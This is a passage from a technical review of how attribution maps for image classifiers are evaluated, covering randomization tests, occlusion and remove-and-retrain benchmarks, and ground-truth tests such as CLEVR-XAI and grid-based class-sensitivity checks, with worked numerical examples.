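The new ranking also has problems. Entropy doesn't depend on where values are in the map, so swapping a map's left and right halves would give a score of 0, even though nearly every pixel's value could have changed. If a map's entropy is already near the maximum, it has little room to rise, so this test can penalize noisy maps, which the original test favours.

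The image-recovery theory suggests that Guided Backpropagation's map may also become more complex after randomization because the background of the photograph returns. If so, the method would earn a good score for a behaviour that critics regard as a fault.

Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the tests are. They applied small disturbances to the images or weights, which should not change a test's results, and large ones, which should. Each test received a score between 0 and 1. In 16 combinations of network, dataset and group of methods, Efficient MPRT scored highest nine times and Smooth MPRT seven times. The original test never scored highest, but the margins were often tiny (0.651 against 0.650 in one case), and the original test beat Smooth MPRT in all four combinations with the group containing the absolute gradient, Gradient × Input and the z+ rule. All scores lay between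 0.52 and 0.74. A high reliability score does not guarantee that a test measures faithfulness.

### The order of the layers

Bottom-up randomization avoids the objections about trained lower layers, and Binder and colleagues had suggested that it might behave better because it destroys the strong activations. But randomizing the lower layers also destroys the features themselves, so a method that depends on those features will produce a different map even if it is insensitive to the upper layers. Guided Backpropagation's known weakness is its insensitivity to the upper layers, which a bottom-up test or one that randomizes everything at once can easily miss.

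The order can change the result for other methods too. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) tested a method that masks parts of an image to explain how close two images are in a network's internal representation. In an example with a bee and a fly, shuffling the weights of one layer at a time gave rank correlations of about 0.1 for three layers and 0.92 for the fourth. In the top-down and bottom-up cascades, every correlation was between −0.18 and 0.30, so the cascades alone would not have shown that shuffling one of the layers made almost no difference.

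### Passing, failing and ranking

Binder and colleagues suggest two refinements that would keep the top-down order. Experimenters could compare only the pixels that the trained lower layers respond to, and could leave out the relevance that passes through skip connections. Both refinements would have to be adapted to each architecture, so the test would differ between networks.

They accept the principle behind the test, and they still accept the similarity score as a yes-or-no check, but not as a way to rank the methods that pass. Yona and Greenfeld also accept the principle but consider the requirement too weak to distinguish between the existing methods.

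Even whether a method passes or fails depends on which weights are randomized. Hedström and colleagues report that all ten methods they tested pass, including Guided Backpropagation and the z+ rule, because every map changed to some degree when they randomized the model. This is consistent with the finding that Guided Backpropagation maps stay identical when only the last layer of VGG-16 is randomized. Trained lower layers and skip connections cannot justify that result, or the near-identical z+ maps for two classes in a network that has not been randomized. But if one method has an SSIM of 0.3 after randomization and another has 0.5, that is not a good reason to prefer the first, because the difference may reflect noise, blank areas or preserved features.

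## Experiments that remove parts of the image

Occlusion tests, unlike randomization tests, leave the trained network unchanged. They remove parts of the image, starting with those that a map scores highest. If the map is faithful, the network's score for the class should fall quickly. Much of the experimental support for Guided Backpropagation and LRP comes from such tests, but the results depend heavily on how the experimenter removes the pixels.

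### The procedure

An occlusion test has five steps:

1. Compute a map and divide the image into regions, which can be single pixels or square patches.
2. Rank the regions by attribution. For patches, add up or average the values of their pixels.
3. Replace the top region with something meant to be uninformative, such as grey, random values or a blurred copy, and record the logit or the probability of the class.
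4. Do the same with the next region, leaving the earlier replacements in place, and continue down the ranking.
5. Average the drop in the score over all steps and images.

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, wrote the result as the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big(f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\big)\Big\rangle$$

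Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ of the $L$ removals, $f$ is the score, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all images. A higher AOPC is better. Some later studies instead report the average remaining score, for which lower is better.

In the small network with two pixels, logit A is 3 for the image (2, 1). Setting pixel 1 to zero leaves it at 3, and setting pixel 2 to zero lowers it to 0. These drops of 0 and 3 equal the Gradient × Input map. The z+ map, (2, 1), ranks the pixels in the wrong order.

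| Method | Pixel removed first | Logit A after 0, 1 and 2 removals | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 2 | 3, 0, 0 | 2 |
| z+ rule | 1 | 3, 3, 0 | 1 |

This result may not hold for deep networks. Even here, the exact match is partly luck. When pixel 1 goes to zero, $2h_1$ falls by 4, $-h_2$ rises by 3 and $h_3$ rises by 1, so the changes cancel. The changes for logit B don't cancel, and Gradient × Input overstates the effect of removing pixel 1.

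In a deep network, replacing a patch can switch many thousands of neurons on or off, so the noisy gradient at the original image may predict the new score poorly. A map from a modified rule can be better than the gradient at finding the regions that matter, even if it is wrong about individual pixels.

### LRP, the deconvnet and the gradient on three datasets

Samek and colleagues used 5,040 images from each of three datasets: ImageNet and two collections of scene photographs, MIT Places and SUN397. CaffeNet classified the ImageNet images, and a network trained on MIT Places classified both sets of scenes. The researchers replaced 100 patches of 9 × 9 pixels, one at a time, with random values, altering 15.7 per cent of each image. They repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance.

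LRP had the highest AOPC on all three datasets, the deconvnet came second and the gradient last. On SUN397, removing patches in the order given by the gradient lowered the class score less than removing them at random. The network was not trained on SUN397 images, and Samek and colleagues suggest that its derivatives are unreliable for images unlike its training data.

The study compared the plain gradient with two forms of LRP, LRP-α2β1 and LRP-ε, and LRP-ε did slightly better. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, the smaller of its two settings, LRP-ε is nearly the same as Gradient × Input, which the study did not include. LRP ranked first, but this is therefore weak evidence against gradient methods in general.

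LRP may also have benefited from keeping the signs of its values. For the gradient, the researchers combined each pixel's three colour values into a norm, which is never negative, so a patch that lowers the score could rank near the top even though removing it would raise the score. The LRP maps ranked such patches last. The comparison between the gradient and the deconvnet is fairer because both used norms, and the deconvnet's modified rule did better.

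All five researchers had also worked on the original LRP paper. They argue that the test does not favour their method, because removing patches is unrelated to conservation. They also found that AOPC rose with accuracy as a network trained on CIFAR-10, and they take this as a sign that the maps reflect how well a network has learned. But a better-trained network usually gives its predicted class a higher score, so that score can also fall further when patches are removed.

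### Blurred patches on newer networks

Binder and colleagues ran a gentler version of the test, using the same three networks and 1,000 ImageNet images as in their randomization experiments. They took the 30 patches with the highest average attribution and replaced each with the same area from a blurred copy of the photograph. Blurring removes the texture but keeps the colours, so the result looks less unnatural than an image with patches of random values. The patches were 8 or 15 pixels wide, so the replacements covered at most 3.8 or 13.5 per cent of a 224 × 224 image.

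In the experiments by Binder and colleagues, Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly beat Gradient, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients. This nearly reverses the ranking from the randomization test. The results are reported as curves of the softmax probability, without a table of numbers. The result for Guided Backpropagation agrees with the test by Gu and colleagues, who replaced a single patch per image and found that this method did best on VGG-16.

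One of the LRP rules in this experiment is closer to a gradient method than its name suggests. It is a form of LRP-αβ that chooses $\beta$ separately for each neuron. If $P$ is the sum of the neuron's positive contributions and $N$ the absolute sum of its negative ones, the rule requires

$$\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}=\frac{N}{P},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta=\frac{N}{P-N},\quad \alpha=\frac{P}{P-N}$$

Without a bias, $P-N$ is the neuron's sum $z$. Each contribution's share is then the contribution divided by $z$, which is LRP-0 and therefore Gradient × Input, except that Binder and colleagues limit $\beta$ to 3. For the neuron with contributions of 10 and −9.9, the limit reduces the shares from 100 and −99 times the neuron's relevance to 4 and −3 times. (The paper prints $P+N$ in the denominator, which must be a mistake, because $\beta$ could then never exceed 1/2 and the limit would have no effect.)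 If this rule is among the variants that score higher than Gradient × Input, limiting the amplification is enough to improve the score, without discarding the negative evidence.

Blurring may favour Guided Backpropagation because it removes edges, which is where the method's maps concentrate. The comparison includes only attribution methods, so it does not show how well a plain edge detector would have done.

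A method can also do well in these tests without being sensitive to the class. Samek and colleagues explained only the class that the network predicted. If a photograph shows one main object, a method that highlights that object for every class will still identify the right patches. Even the z+ rule could therefore score well.

Binder and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion is an imperfect criterion because it produces partly implausible images and its results depend on what replaces the removed parts. They consider it useful because it tests explanations of the trained network itself.

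### Retraining after removal

The drop in an occlusion test may come from the strangeness of the altered image rather than the loss of information. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) tried to separate these causes by retraining the network. Its test, ROAR (remove and retrain), replaces the highest-scoring 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of pixels with the average colour in both the training and test images. New networks are then trained on the altered images. If the map found the important pixels, these networks should be less accurate.

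They ran ROAR with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Food 101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds). Each result is an average over five networks. They also tested the reverse, keeping the highest-scoring pixels and removing the rest. In total, they created 540 altered datasets.

The network classified 76.68 per cent of intact ImageNet images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent when randomly chosen pixels making up 90 per cent of each image were replaced, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information needed to classify the images was therefore still present, but the original network could not use it.

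Gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than random removal on every dataset and at every level. They were also no better than a Sobel filter, a simple edge detector. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar result for CIFAR-10, where removing pixels in the order given by Guided Backpropagation or Integrated Gradients did not reduce accuracy until 70 per cent were gone.

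These results contradict the idea that Guided Backpropagation is good at finding important pixels, but they are not a reason to prefer the gradient methods. With 90 per cent of the pixels removed, the best and the worst of the three methods differed by only 3.62 percentage points on ImageNet, 4.22 on Birdsnap and 5.17 on Food 101. Hooker and colleagues did not test LRP.

The comparison with random removal also depends on the signs of the scores. When pixels were ranked by their squared scores, all three methods did slightly better than random. Squaring can change a ranking only if some scores are negative, so the original rankings must have put pixels with strongly negative scores last. On ImageNet, where the sign often depends on the background, such a pixel may belong to the same object as a strongly positive one.

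Two methods that average over noisy copies of the image did much better than random removal. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each copy's scores before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which keeps the scores' signs, did worse than random removal. The best results came from applying SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad to the gradient on ImageNet and Food 101, and to Guided Backpropagation on Birdsnap.

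### What the model uses and what the data contain

Hooker and colleagues justified retraining with an experiment on artificial data. Each example had 16 noisy features, only four of which carried information about the label. They removed the 12 uninformative features first, which is the order the worst possible map would give. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until 75 per cent of the features were gone and only the informative ones were left to remove. They conclude that a test without retraining can make a worthless ranking look good.

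However, a feature can carry no information about the label and still matter to the model. Suppose the label depends on a signal $s$, and three features also contain the same noise $n$:

$$x_1=s+n,\qquad x_2=-s+n,\qquad x_3=n$$

Suppose the features are $x_1=s+n$, $x_2=n-s$ and $x_3=n$. A model that computes $x_1-x_3$ recovers $s$ exactly. Feature $x_3$ alone reveals nothing about $s$, but setting it to zero leaves the model with $s+n$, so it makes mistakes. A model retrained without $x_3$ can use $x_1-x_2=2s$ instead and lose no accuracy. The drop without retraining shows that the original model relied on $x_3$, and the preserved accuracy after retraining shows that the other features contain enough information.

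The artificial data have the same structure. A linear model fitted to them will usually give the 12 uninformative features some weight, because they help it subtract the shared noise. The ranking that removes these features first is therefore the worst one for describing the data, but not necessarily for describing the model.

ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained network, but an attribution map is meant to explain the original one, so a poor ROAR score does not prove that the map is unfaithful. Hooker and colleagues accept that the two networks differ, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. A good score is therefore more meaningful than a bad one.

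### Information in the shape of the removed area

Retraining also lets a network learn from the pattern of the removed pixels. For example, a dataset might contain two-pixel images, (1, 0) for the class "left" and (0, 1) for the class "right". A perfect map would always mark the bright pixel. Replacing this pixel with the average brightness, 0.5, turns the images into (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). A retrained network can still classify both images correctly from the position of the grey pixel, so the perfect map gets the worst possible score. With a fill-in value of 0, both images become (0, 0) and accuracy falls to chance.

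Photographs can have the same problem. If a map marks a bird exactly, removing the marked pixels leaves a bird-shaped grey area. If it marks edges, as Guided Backpropagation does, the grey pixels may trace the bird's outline.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analysed this leak with information theory. They found that the shape of the removed area strongly affects the results, independently of the removed pixel values. Their test, ROAD (remove and debias), reduces the effect of the leak without retraining the network, which saves up to 99 per cent of the computation. They report that with ROAD, rankings of attribution methods are more consistent across different ways of running the test.

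### Fill-in values and removal order

The fill-in value can reverse the ranking of two methods even without retraining. In the small network, a value of 0 made Gradient × Input look better than the z+ rule for logit A. With a value of 2, replacing pixel 1 changes nothing because pixel 1 is already 2, and replacing pixel 2 raises logit A from 3 to 6.

| Fill-in value | Average drop, Gradient × Input | Average drop, z+ rule |
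|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | −2 | −1 |

Filling the removed pixels with 0 favors Gradient × Input because that method estimates the effect of setting the input to zero. A fill-in value also favors Integrated Gradients when it matches that method's baseline. No value is neutral for every method, so a result that holds for only one fill-in value is weak evidence.

When pixels are redundant, the order of removal can change which map does better. Take the model $f=\max(x_1,x_2)+0.6\,x_3$ and the image (1, 1, 1), which scores 1.6. Removing $x_1$ leaves the score unchanged, because $x_2$ keeps the maximum at 1, while removing $x_3$ lowers it by 0.6. A map that puts $x_3$ first therefore does better on a test that removes the top pixel. But keeping only $x_1$ gives 1.0 and keeping only $x_3$ gives 0.6, so a map that puts $x_1$ first does better on a test that keeps only the top pixel.

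Both tests describe the model correctly, but removing the top pixels measures whether the model can do without them, while keeping only those pixels measures whether they are enough by themselves. Hooker and colleagues found little difference between the methods when they kept the top pixels, so how good a method looks can depend on which test a study reports.

### Patch size and smooth maps

Averaging over patches should help noisy maps most. LRP maps are usually smoother than gradient maps, so they have less noise to remove. This makes it less likely that patch-based tests favour LRP for its smoothness alone. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, averaging over a patch of 15 × 15 pixels reduces it to a fifteenth of its strength in a single pixel, and averaging over 8 × 8 pixels reduces it to an eighth.

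Averaging a signed map can also remove information, because positive and negative values cancel. A patch with the values 5, −5, 5 and −5 has an average of 0 and would rank below a patch with the value 1 everywhere. If the experimenter takes absolute values first, the averages are 5 and 1, and the order is reversed. Gradient maps often change sign across an edge, so their results in patch tests may depend on whether the experimenter takes absolute values before averaging.

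Smooth maps have a clearer advantage when a test removes single pixels and retrains the network. If the map is noisy, the removed pixels are scattered and the retrained network can guess them from their neighbours, whereas a smooth map leads the test to remove whole areas, which are harder to fill in. This may partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad do well, since Hooker and colleagues observed that both seem to remove whole objects.

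Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested for this bias by processing finished maps without consulting the network or the data. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, states that such a step $T$ cannot add information about the network $f$ to a map $R$:

$$I\big(f;T(R)\big)\le I(f;R)$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one variable from another. Blurring is a step of this kind, so a blurred map cannot contain more information about the network than the original, yet it often had a better ROAR score. Song and colleagues found a consistent association between blurriness and good scores on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CUB-200 (photographs of birds), and the same pattern in ROAD.

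*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* gives one example of the effect. Grad-CAM did slightly better in ROAR than the paper's own method, InputIBA, and the researchers suspected this was because Grad-CAM's maps are smooth. When they smoothed the InputIBA maps, the two methods scored about the same.

A better ROAR score alone therefore does not show that a map contains more information about the network. The bias also works against Guided Backpropagation, whose maps consist of thin, sharp lines. This sharpness may partly explain its poor ROAR result and that of the speckled gradient maps.

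### A comparison from 2026

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports more recent figures for VGG-16 and ResNet-50, as well as results for a vision transformer. Its main contribution is a theory that describes gradients and LRP-αβ as outcomes of a two-player game. The comparison is a case study that uses 565 test images from 50 classes of ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with exact object outlines.

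Two occlusion tests, run without retraining, replace the removed pixels with the image's average value. Pixel flipping removes about 520 pixels at a time, wherever they are in the image, and averages the class score over the first fifth of the removals. The patch test removes squares of 39 × 39 pixels, ranked by total attribution, and averages the logit over all the removals. Lower scores are better in both tests.

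For each method with adjustable settings, the researchers chose one setting that did well in the occlusion tests and another whose results matched the object outlines well. They made both choices using 50 separate images. The table shows results for the setting chosen for occlusion unless otherwise noted.

| Method | VGG-16, pixels | VGG-16, patches | ResNet-50, pixels | ResNet-50, patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
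| Gradient | 10.96 | 6.470 | 5.91 | 5.027 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.24 | 5.768 | 5.19 | 4.489 |
| Integrated Gradients | 11.89 | 6.438 | 5.82 | 4.952 |
| LRP-ε | 8.17 | 5.489 | 4.91 | 4.280 |
| LRP-γ | 7.89 | 5.078 | 4.43 | 3.931 |
| LRP-γ, chosen by outlines | 10.07 | 5.010 | 4.53 | 3.935 |
| LRP-α2β1, fixed setting | 9.49 | 5.179 | 4.71 | 4.017 |
| Grad-CAM | 12.47 | 5.640 | 6.15 | 4.344 |

On ResNet-50, LRP-γ beat Gradient and SmoothGrad in both tests with either setting. In pixel flipping on VGG-16, LRP-γ did best with the setting chosen for occlusion, but with the setting chosen by outlines it lost to SmoothGrad, by 10.07 to 9.24.

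The researchers tried 30 settings for LRP-γ, three for SmoothGrad and only one for Gradient. This uneven tuning does not explain the result on ResNet-50, where LRP-α2β1, which was not tuned, also beat the gradient methods in the table. On VGG-16, LRP-α2β1 won in the patch test but came slightly behind SmoothGrad in pixel flipping.

LRP's lead does not seem to require discarding all negative contributions. For VGG-16, the value of $\gamma$ chosen for occlusion was 0.1, the smallest tested. This increases positive weights by only 10 per cent, so LRP-γ stays close to LRP-ε, which also did well. The table has no row for the z+ rule, which discards all negative contributions.

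Grad-CAM's results depended heavily on the size of the removed regions. It did worse than the plain gradient on both networks in pixel flipping, but beat the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on both in the patch test. A patch of 39 × 39 pixels is so large that the fine detail missing from Grad-CAM hardly affects the ranking. Pixel flipping favours methods that capture fine detail. It may also favour methods that scatter the removed pixels, because this adds a fine pattern of grey dots that the network never saw in training.

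*Playing the Network Backward* does not include Guided Backpropagation or Gradient × Input in this comparison. Its results strengthen the case for LRP against three of the gradient methods, but the main occlusion evidence about Guided Backpropagation is still Binder and colleagues' experiment with blurred patches.

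## Tests where the right answer is known

When an experimenter already knows which part of an image determines the network's answer, they can check whether the attribution map marks that part. This test uses the trained network and an ordinary image, whereas randomization tests alter the network and occlusion tests alter the image.

These tests only work if the network uses the evidence the experimenter expects, which is rarely certain with photographs. Arras and colleagues mention a classifier that mistook a lush, hilly landscape for a "herd of sheep". A faithful map for that answer would highlight the grass, but a test that checked for highlighted sheep would count it as wrong. Researchers therefore mostly build artificial data, where they control what information each image contains.

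### Signal and distractor

The simplest case is a linear model with two pixels. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, generated inputs by adding a signal, which depends on the quantity $y$ that the model should predict, to a distractor, which has nothing to do with $y$:

$$x=a_s\,y+a_d\,\epsilon,\qquad a_s=(1,0),\quad a_d=(1,1)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a random number. The signal affects only pixel 1, while the distractor shifts both pixels equally, as a change in lighting might. To recover $y$ exactly, the weights $w$ have to meet two conditions:

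$$w\cdot a_s=1,\qquad w\cdot a_d=0$$

The only solution is $w=(1,-1)$. The model subtracts pixel 2 from pixel 1 to cancel the distractor, so its weights do not point in the direction of the signal.

Suppose $y=0.5$ and $\epsilon=2$. The image is then (2.5, 2) and the output is 0.5.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 1 | −1 |
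| LRP-0 | 2.5 | −2 |

The gradient is the weight vector. Guided Backpropagation gives the same map because a linear model has no ReLUs for its modified rule to act on. LRP-0, the form of LRP that Kindermans and colleagues analysed here, multiplies each weight by its pixel. The result is the signal's contribution, (0.5, 0), plus the distractor's, (2, −2). The distractor's two terms sum to zero in the output but remain in the map, and Kindermans and colleagues attribute the noise in LRP-0 maps of deep networks to such leftover terms.

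The distractor largely determines the direction of the weights. If it changes to (1, 2), the weights become (1, −0.5), although the signal is the same. If the signal changes to (2, 1) instead, the weights stay at (1, −1), so nobody can work out the signal from the weights alone.

The z+ rule happens to give the correct map here, (0.5, 0), because pixel 1 makes the only positive contribution. But if the signal darkened pixel 1 instead of brightening it, the weights would be (−1, 1) and the image (1.5, 2). The z+ rule would then assign all the relevance to pixel 2, which contains no signal.

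As a remedy, Kindermans and colleagues propose PatternAttribution, which estimates the signal's direction from the data. For a linear estimate, their condition leads to $a=\mathrm{cov}[x,y]/\sigma_y^2$, which equals $a_s$ in the example if $\epsilon$ is independent of $y$. Sixt and colleagues later found that the method's maps barely depend on the upper layers of a deep network, so a correct answer for a linear model does not guarantee a faithful map for a deep one.

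How far the argument applies to real classifiers depends on their data. If the disturbance is unstructured noise, no choice of weights can cancel it, and the smallest suitable weight vector points along the signal. Kindermans and colleagues tested this on VGG-16 and found that, for individual neurons, a direction learned from the data captured more of the relevant information than the weight vector did. This suggests that structured distractors are common.

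The maps in the table are less clearly wrong. Like the shared noise in the ROAR example, pixel 2 contains no signal but still affects the model's output. Setting it to zero raises the output from 0.5 to 2.5, exactly the change that LRP-0's value of −2 predicts. The example shows that these methods do not reveal what the model has detected, but the gradient and LRP-0 correctly describe how it computes its output.

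### Questions about rendered scenes

Arras and colleagues built a larger test, CLEVR-XAI, from computer-generated pictures, each containing 3 to 10 geometric objects that differ in colour, material, size and shape. A neural network receives a picture and a question, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and chooses one of 28 possible answers. Because a program creates the scene and the question, the researchers can also generate a mask of the exact pixels that belong to the object the question is about.

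The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions, each about a single object, and 100,000 complex ones that may involve counting, comparisons or spatial relations. Different questions about the same picture have different masks, so a method that always highlights every object cannot do well. The background is plain grey and contains no useful information.

Two scores compare a map with the mask, after the three colour values at each pixel have become one non-negative number:

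- Mass accuracy is the share of the total attribution that lies inside the mask.
- Rank accuracy takes as many of the highest-scoring pixels as the mask contains and gives the share of them that lie inside it.

Suppose an image has four pixels with attributions of 5, 1, 3 and 1, and the object covers the first two. The mass accuracy is 6/10, or 0.6. The two highest values are 5 and 3, and only the 5 is inside the object, so the rank accuracy is 0.5. Squaring the values would raise the mass accuracy to 26/36, or 0.72, without changing the rank accuracy. Mass accuracy is therefore higher for maps with a few very strong pixels in the right place.

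The table gives average scores for simple questions that the network answered correctly. Large objects are those that cover more than 1,000 of the image's 16,384 pixels.

| Method | Mass, all | Rank, all | Mass, large objects | Rank, large objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
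| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

LRP scored highest on both measures. Guided Backpropagation beat the plain gradient on the full set, but the gradient had higher mass accuracy on large objects. The ranking was similar for complex questions. With the strictest mask, LRP had a mass accuracy of 0.82, Integrated Gradients 0.67, Guided Backpropagation 0.65 and the gradient 0.45.

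Arras and colleagues also counted attribution on any object in the scene, whether or not the question was about it. LRP placed 96 per cent of its attribution on objects and Integrated Gradients 97 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for Guided Backpropagation. Some of the attribution outside the objects may fall on the edges of shadows, which the masks leave out even though the network could use them to recognize shapes.

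The version of LRP that ranked first in this comparison used the z+ rule in every hidden layer and the bounded-input rule at the pixels. A composite with LRP-ε in the last three layers did equally well or slightly worse. Using LRP-ε in every layer did very poorly, as expected from its close relation to Gradient × Input.

Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings on the benchmark itself, and these choices strongly affect the scores of some gradient methods. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 with an average-colour baseline but only 0.27 with a black one. SmoothGrad's mass accuracy would have been at least 0.10 lower with the noise level its inventors recommend and no more than 100 samples. Tuning does not explain LRP's lead, although LRP also had several rules to choose from. With the z+ rule in every layer, including the pixel layer, it still scored 0.80 for mass and 0.69 for rank.

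To check that the network uses the object each question is about, the researchers repeated the comparison with only questions about colour, because an object's colour can be seen only on the object itself. The scores hardly changed, with a mass accuracy of 0.87 for LRP, 0.64 for Guided Backpropagation and 0.49 for the gradient.

### Why CLEVR-XAI and the randomization tests disagree

Arras and colleagues believe their results contradict both the randomization tests and the finding that z+ maps converge. In their 12-layer network, they saw no sign that convergence made the maps worse than those of gradient methods.

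The two sets of results are compatible because of where the question enters the network. Four convolutional layers process the picture. The network then attaches a representation of the question to pairs of positions in the last feature maps and sends the result through seven fully connected layers. A different question therefore changes which neurons in those seven layers are active. The z+ rule and Guided Backpropagation both depend on these activations, so their maps can change with the question even if they don't depend on the chosen logit.

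Arras and colleagues always explained the answer the network had given, so the benchmark never varies the logit separately. The random-logit test does this by starting the backward pass from another class. On the benchmark, a z+ map for the cyan sphere could score perfectly even if it were identical for the answers "metal" and "rubber".

An ordinary classifier receives no question, so its hidden layers do the same computation whichever class the user later asks about. Arras and colleagues say that similar maps for different classes are unsurprising for such a classifier. Their test is good evidence that the z+ rule and Guided Backpropagation can find what the network selected during the forward pass, but it does not show that these methods can separate the evidence for competing answers.

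### Several classes in one picture

The pointing game is a simpler test of location. It counts a hit if the highest-scoring pixel lies inside an object of the target class. When a photograph has one large object in the middle, always choosing the centre pixel does well, so a high score may not show that the attribution method can locate objects.

This test scores only one pixel per map, so the result also depends on how coarse the maps are. KernelSHAP hides whole regions of the image and gives every pixel in a region the same value. *Playing the Network Backward* reports that on a vision transformer, a newer type of image classifier, KernelSHAP hit the object 96.1 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 for LRP-γ (with $\gamma=2$) and 36.1 for the gradient. But KernelSHAP scored a hit if any pixel of its top region touched the object, and it lost its lead when the researchers drew one pixel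 from that region at random. LRP-γ had more of its attribution inside the object's outline, 64.4 per cent against 56.5 for KernelSHAP and 41.1 for the gradient.

A test of class sensitivity requires an image that contains more than one class. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, arranged four ImageNet photographs of different classes in a 2 × 2 grid, using only photographs that the network had individually classified with at least 99 per cent confidence. The score for each class is the share of positive attribution that falls in that class's quarter of the grid, so a map that does not depend on the class gets about 0.25.

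At the pixel level, Guided Backpropagation, Gradient, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients all did poorly on VGG-19 and ResNet-152. Their positive values were almost as likely to lie outside the correct quarter as inside it. LRP did well on both networks with a composite of LRP-ε in the fully connected layers, the z+ rule in the convolutional layers and the bounded-input rule at the pixels. An earlier version of the study, *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), did not include LRP and found every backpropagation method it tested weak at this level.

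LRP's good result depended on favouring positive contributions. When Rao and colleagues replaced the z+ rule with LRP-γ, values of $\gamma$ up to 0.01 gave poor scores, while higher values gave good ones. Their explanation is that LRP-ε in the top layers gives positive relevance to the correct quarter, and a rule that suppresses negative contributions preserves that sign down to the pixels. The class information therefore comes from the top of the network, and the lower layers mainly carry it to the right area.

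This also helps reconcile the grid test with the work of Sixt and colleagues, who found that a similar composite on ResNet-50 still lost much of the information in the upper layers. They used ordinary ImageNet photographs, in which the evidence for two classes often lies on the same object. In a grid, each class has its own quarter, so a method can succeed by brightening that quarter, even if the pattern within it never changes.

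### Class information hidden by noise

Rao and colleagues computed the methods' maps for the last convolutional layer, where Grad-CAM normally works, instead of for the pixels. Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients then located the correct quarter about as well as Grad-CAM. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage had come from explaining only the top of the network, which is an easier task, so the gradient methods' low scores do not mean that their maps lack information about the class.

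Blurring the finished maps also helped. Suppose the correct part of a picture has two pixels with attributions of 5 and −3, and another part has two with 4 and −5. The correct part has 5 of the 9 units of positive attribution, or 56 per cent. Averaging the pixels within each part gives 1 and −0.5, so all the positive attribution is now in the correct part.

On VGG-19, Integrated Gradients maps blurred in this way scored higher at the input pixels than Grad-CAM did at the last layer. The blur filter was 257 pixels wide on 448 × 448 images, which removes nearly all fine detail. But blurring adds no information about the network, so the original maps must already have contained the correct region.

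Blurring also improved Gradient × Input on VGG-19, but not on ResNet-18. Rao and colleagues suspected that batch normalization was the cause, because it centres the inputs to each layer around zero and so makes the signs of the contributions nearly random. To test this, they repeated the experiment on a version of VGG-19 with batch normalization, and the improvement disappeared. Blurring still improved Integrated Gradients on ResNet-18.

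### Pixels that cannot matter

The right answer in a grid test is not fully certain, because a photograph of one breed of dog may contain real evidence for another. Rao and colleagues therefore ran a stricter version, called DiFull, in which each part of the grid has its own classification head and no connection to the others, so any attribution outside the correct quarter is certainly wrong.

Guided Backpropagation, LRP and the gradient methods all passed almost perfectly, since a backward signal cannot cross a missing connection. Grad-CAM did worse. When the researchers placed two instances of the same class in opposite corners, Grad-CAM marked both, although only one could affect the score. It averages the derivatives over all positions, which discards their locations.

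Missing connections are an easy case, however. A pixel can also be connected to the output and have no influence because its effects cancel. Take a network with

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2),\qquad \text{logit}=h_1-h_2$$

If the pixel values are not negative, the logit equals $x_1$. For the image (1, 3), the hidden neurons output 4 and 3, and the logit is 1.

| Method | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
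|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| LRP-0 | 1 | 0 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 1 | 1 |
| z+ rule | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Guided Backpropagation and the z+ rule both discard the path through $h_2$, so they miss the cancellation. The z+ rule assigns three quarters of the relevance to a pixel that has no effect on the output. A network that passed $x_1$ straight to the output would compute the same function on these images, but its z+ map would be (1, 0).

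Rao and colleagues similarly warn that LRP can assign very different maps to two networks that always produce the same output, and that in some versions of a network it can highlight pixels that have no influence on the output. These constructed cases do not show how often this happens with trained classifiers.

### Removing the parts of a bird

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) gets its known answer from an occlusion test on images similar to those the network was trained on. The dataset has 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. A program can render the same bird without its beak, leaving no grey patch. Hesse and colleagues also removed random parts from half of the training images, so the network learned to handle incomplete birds.

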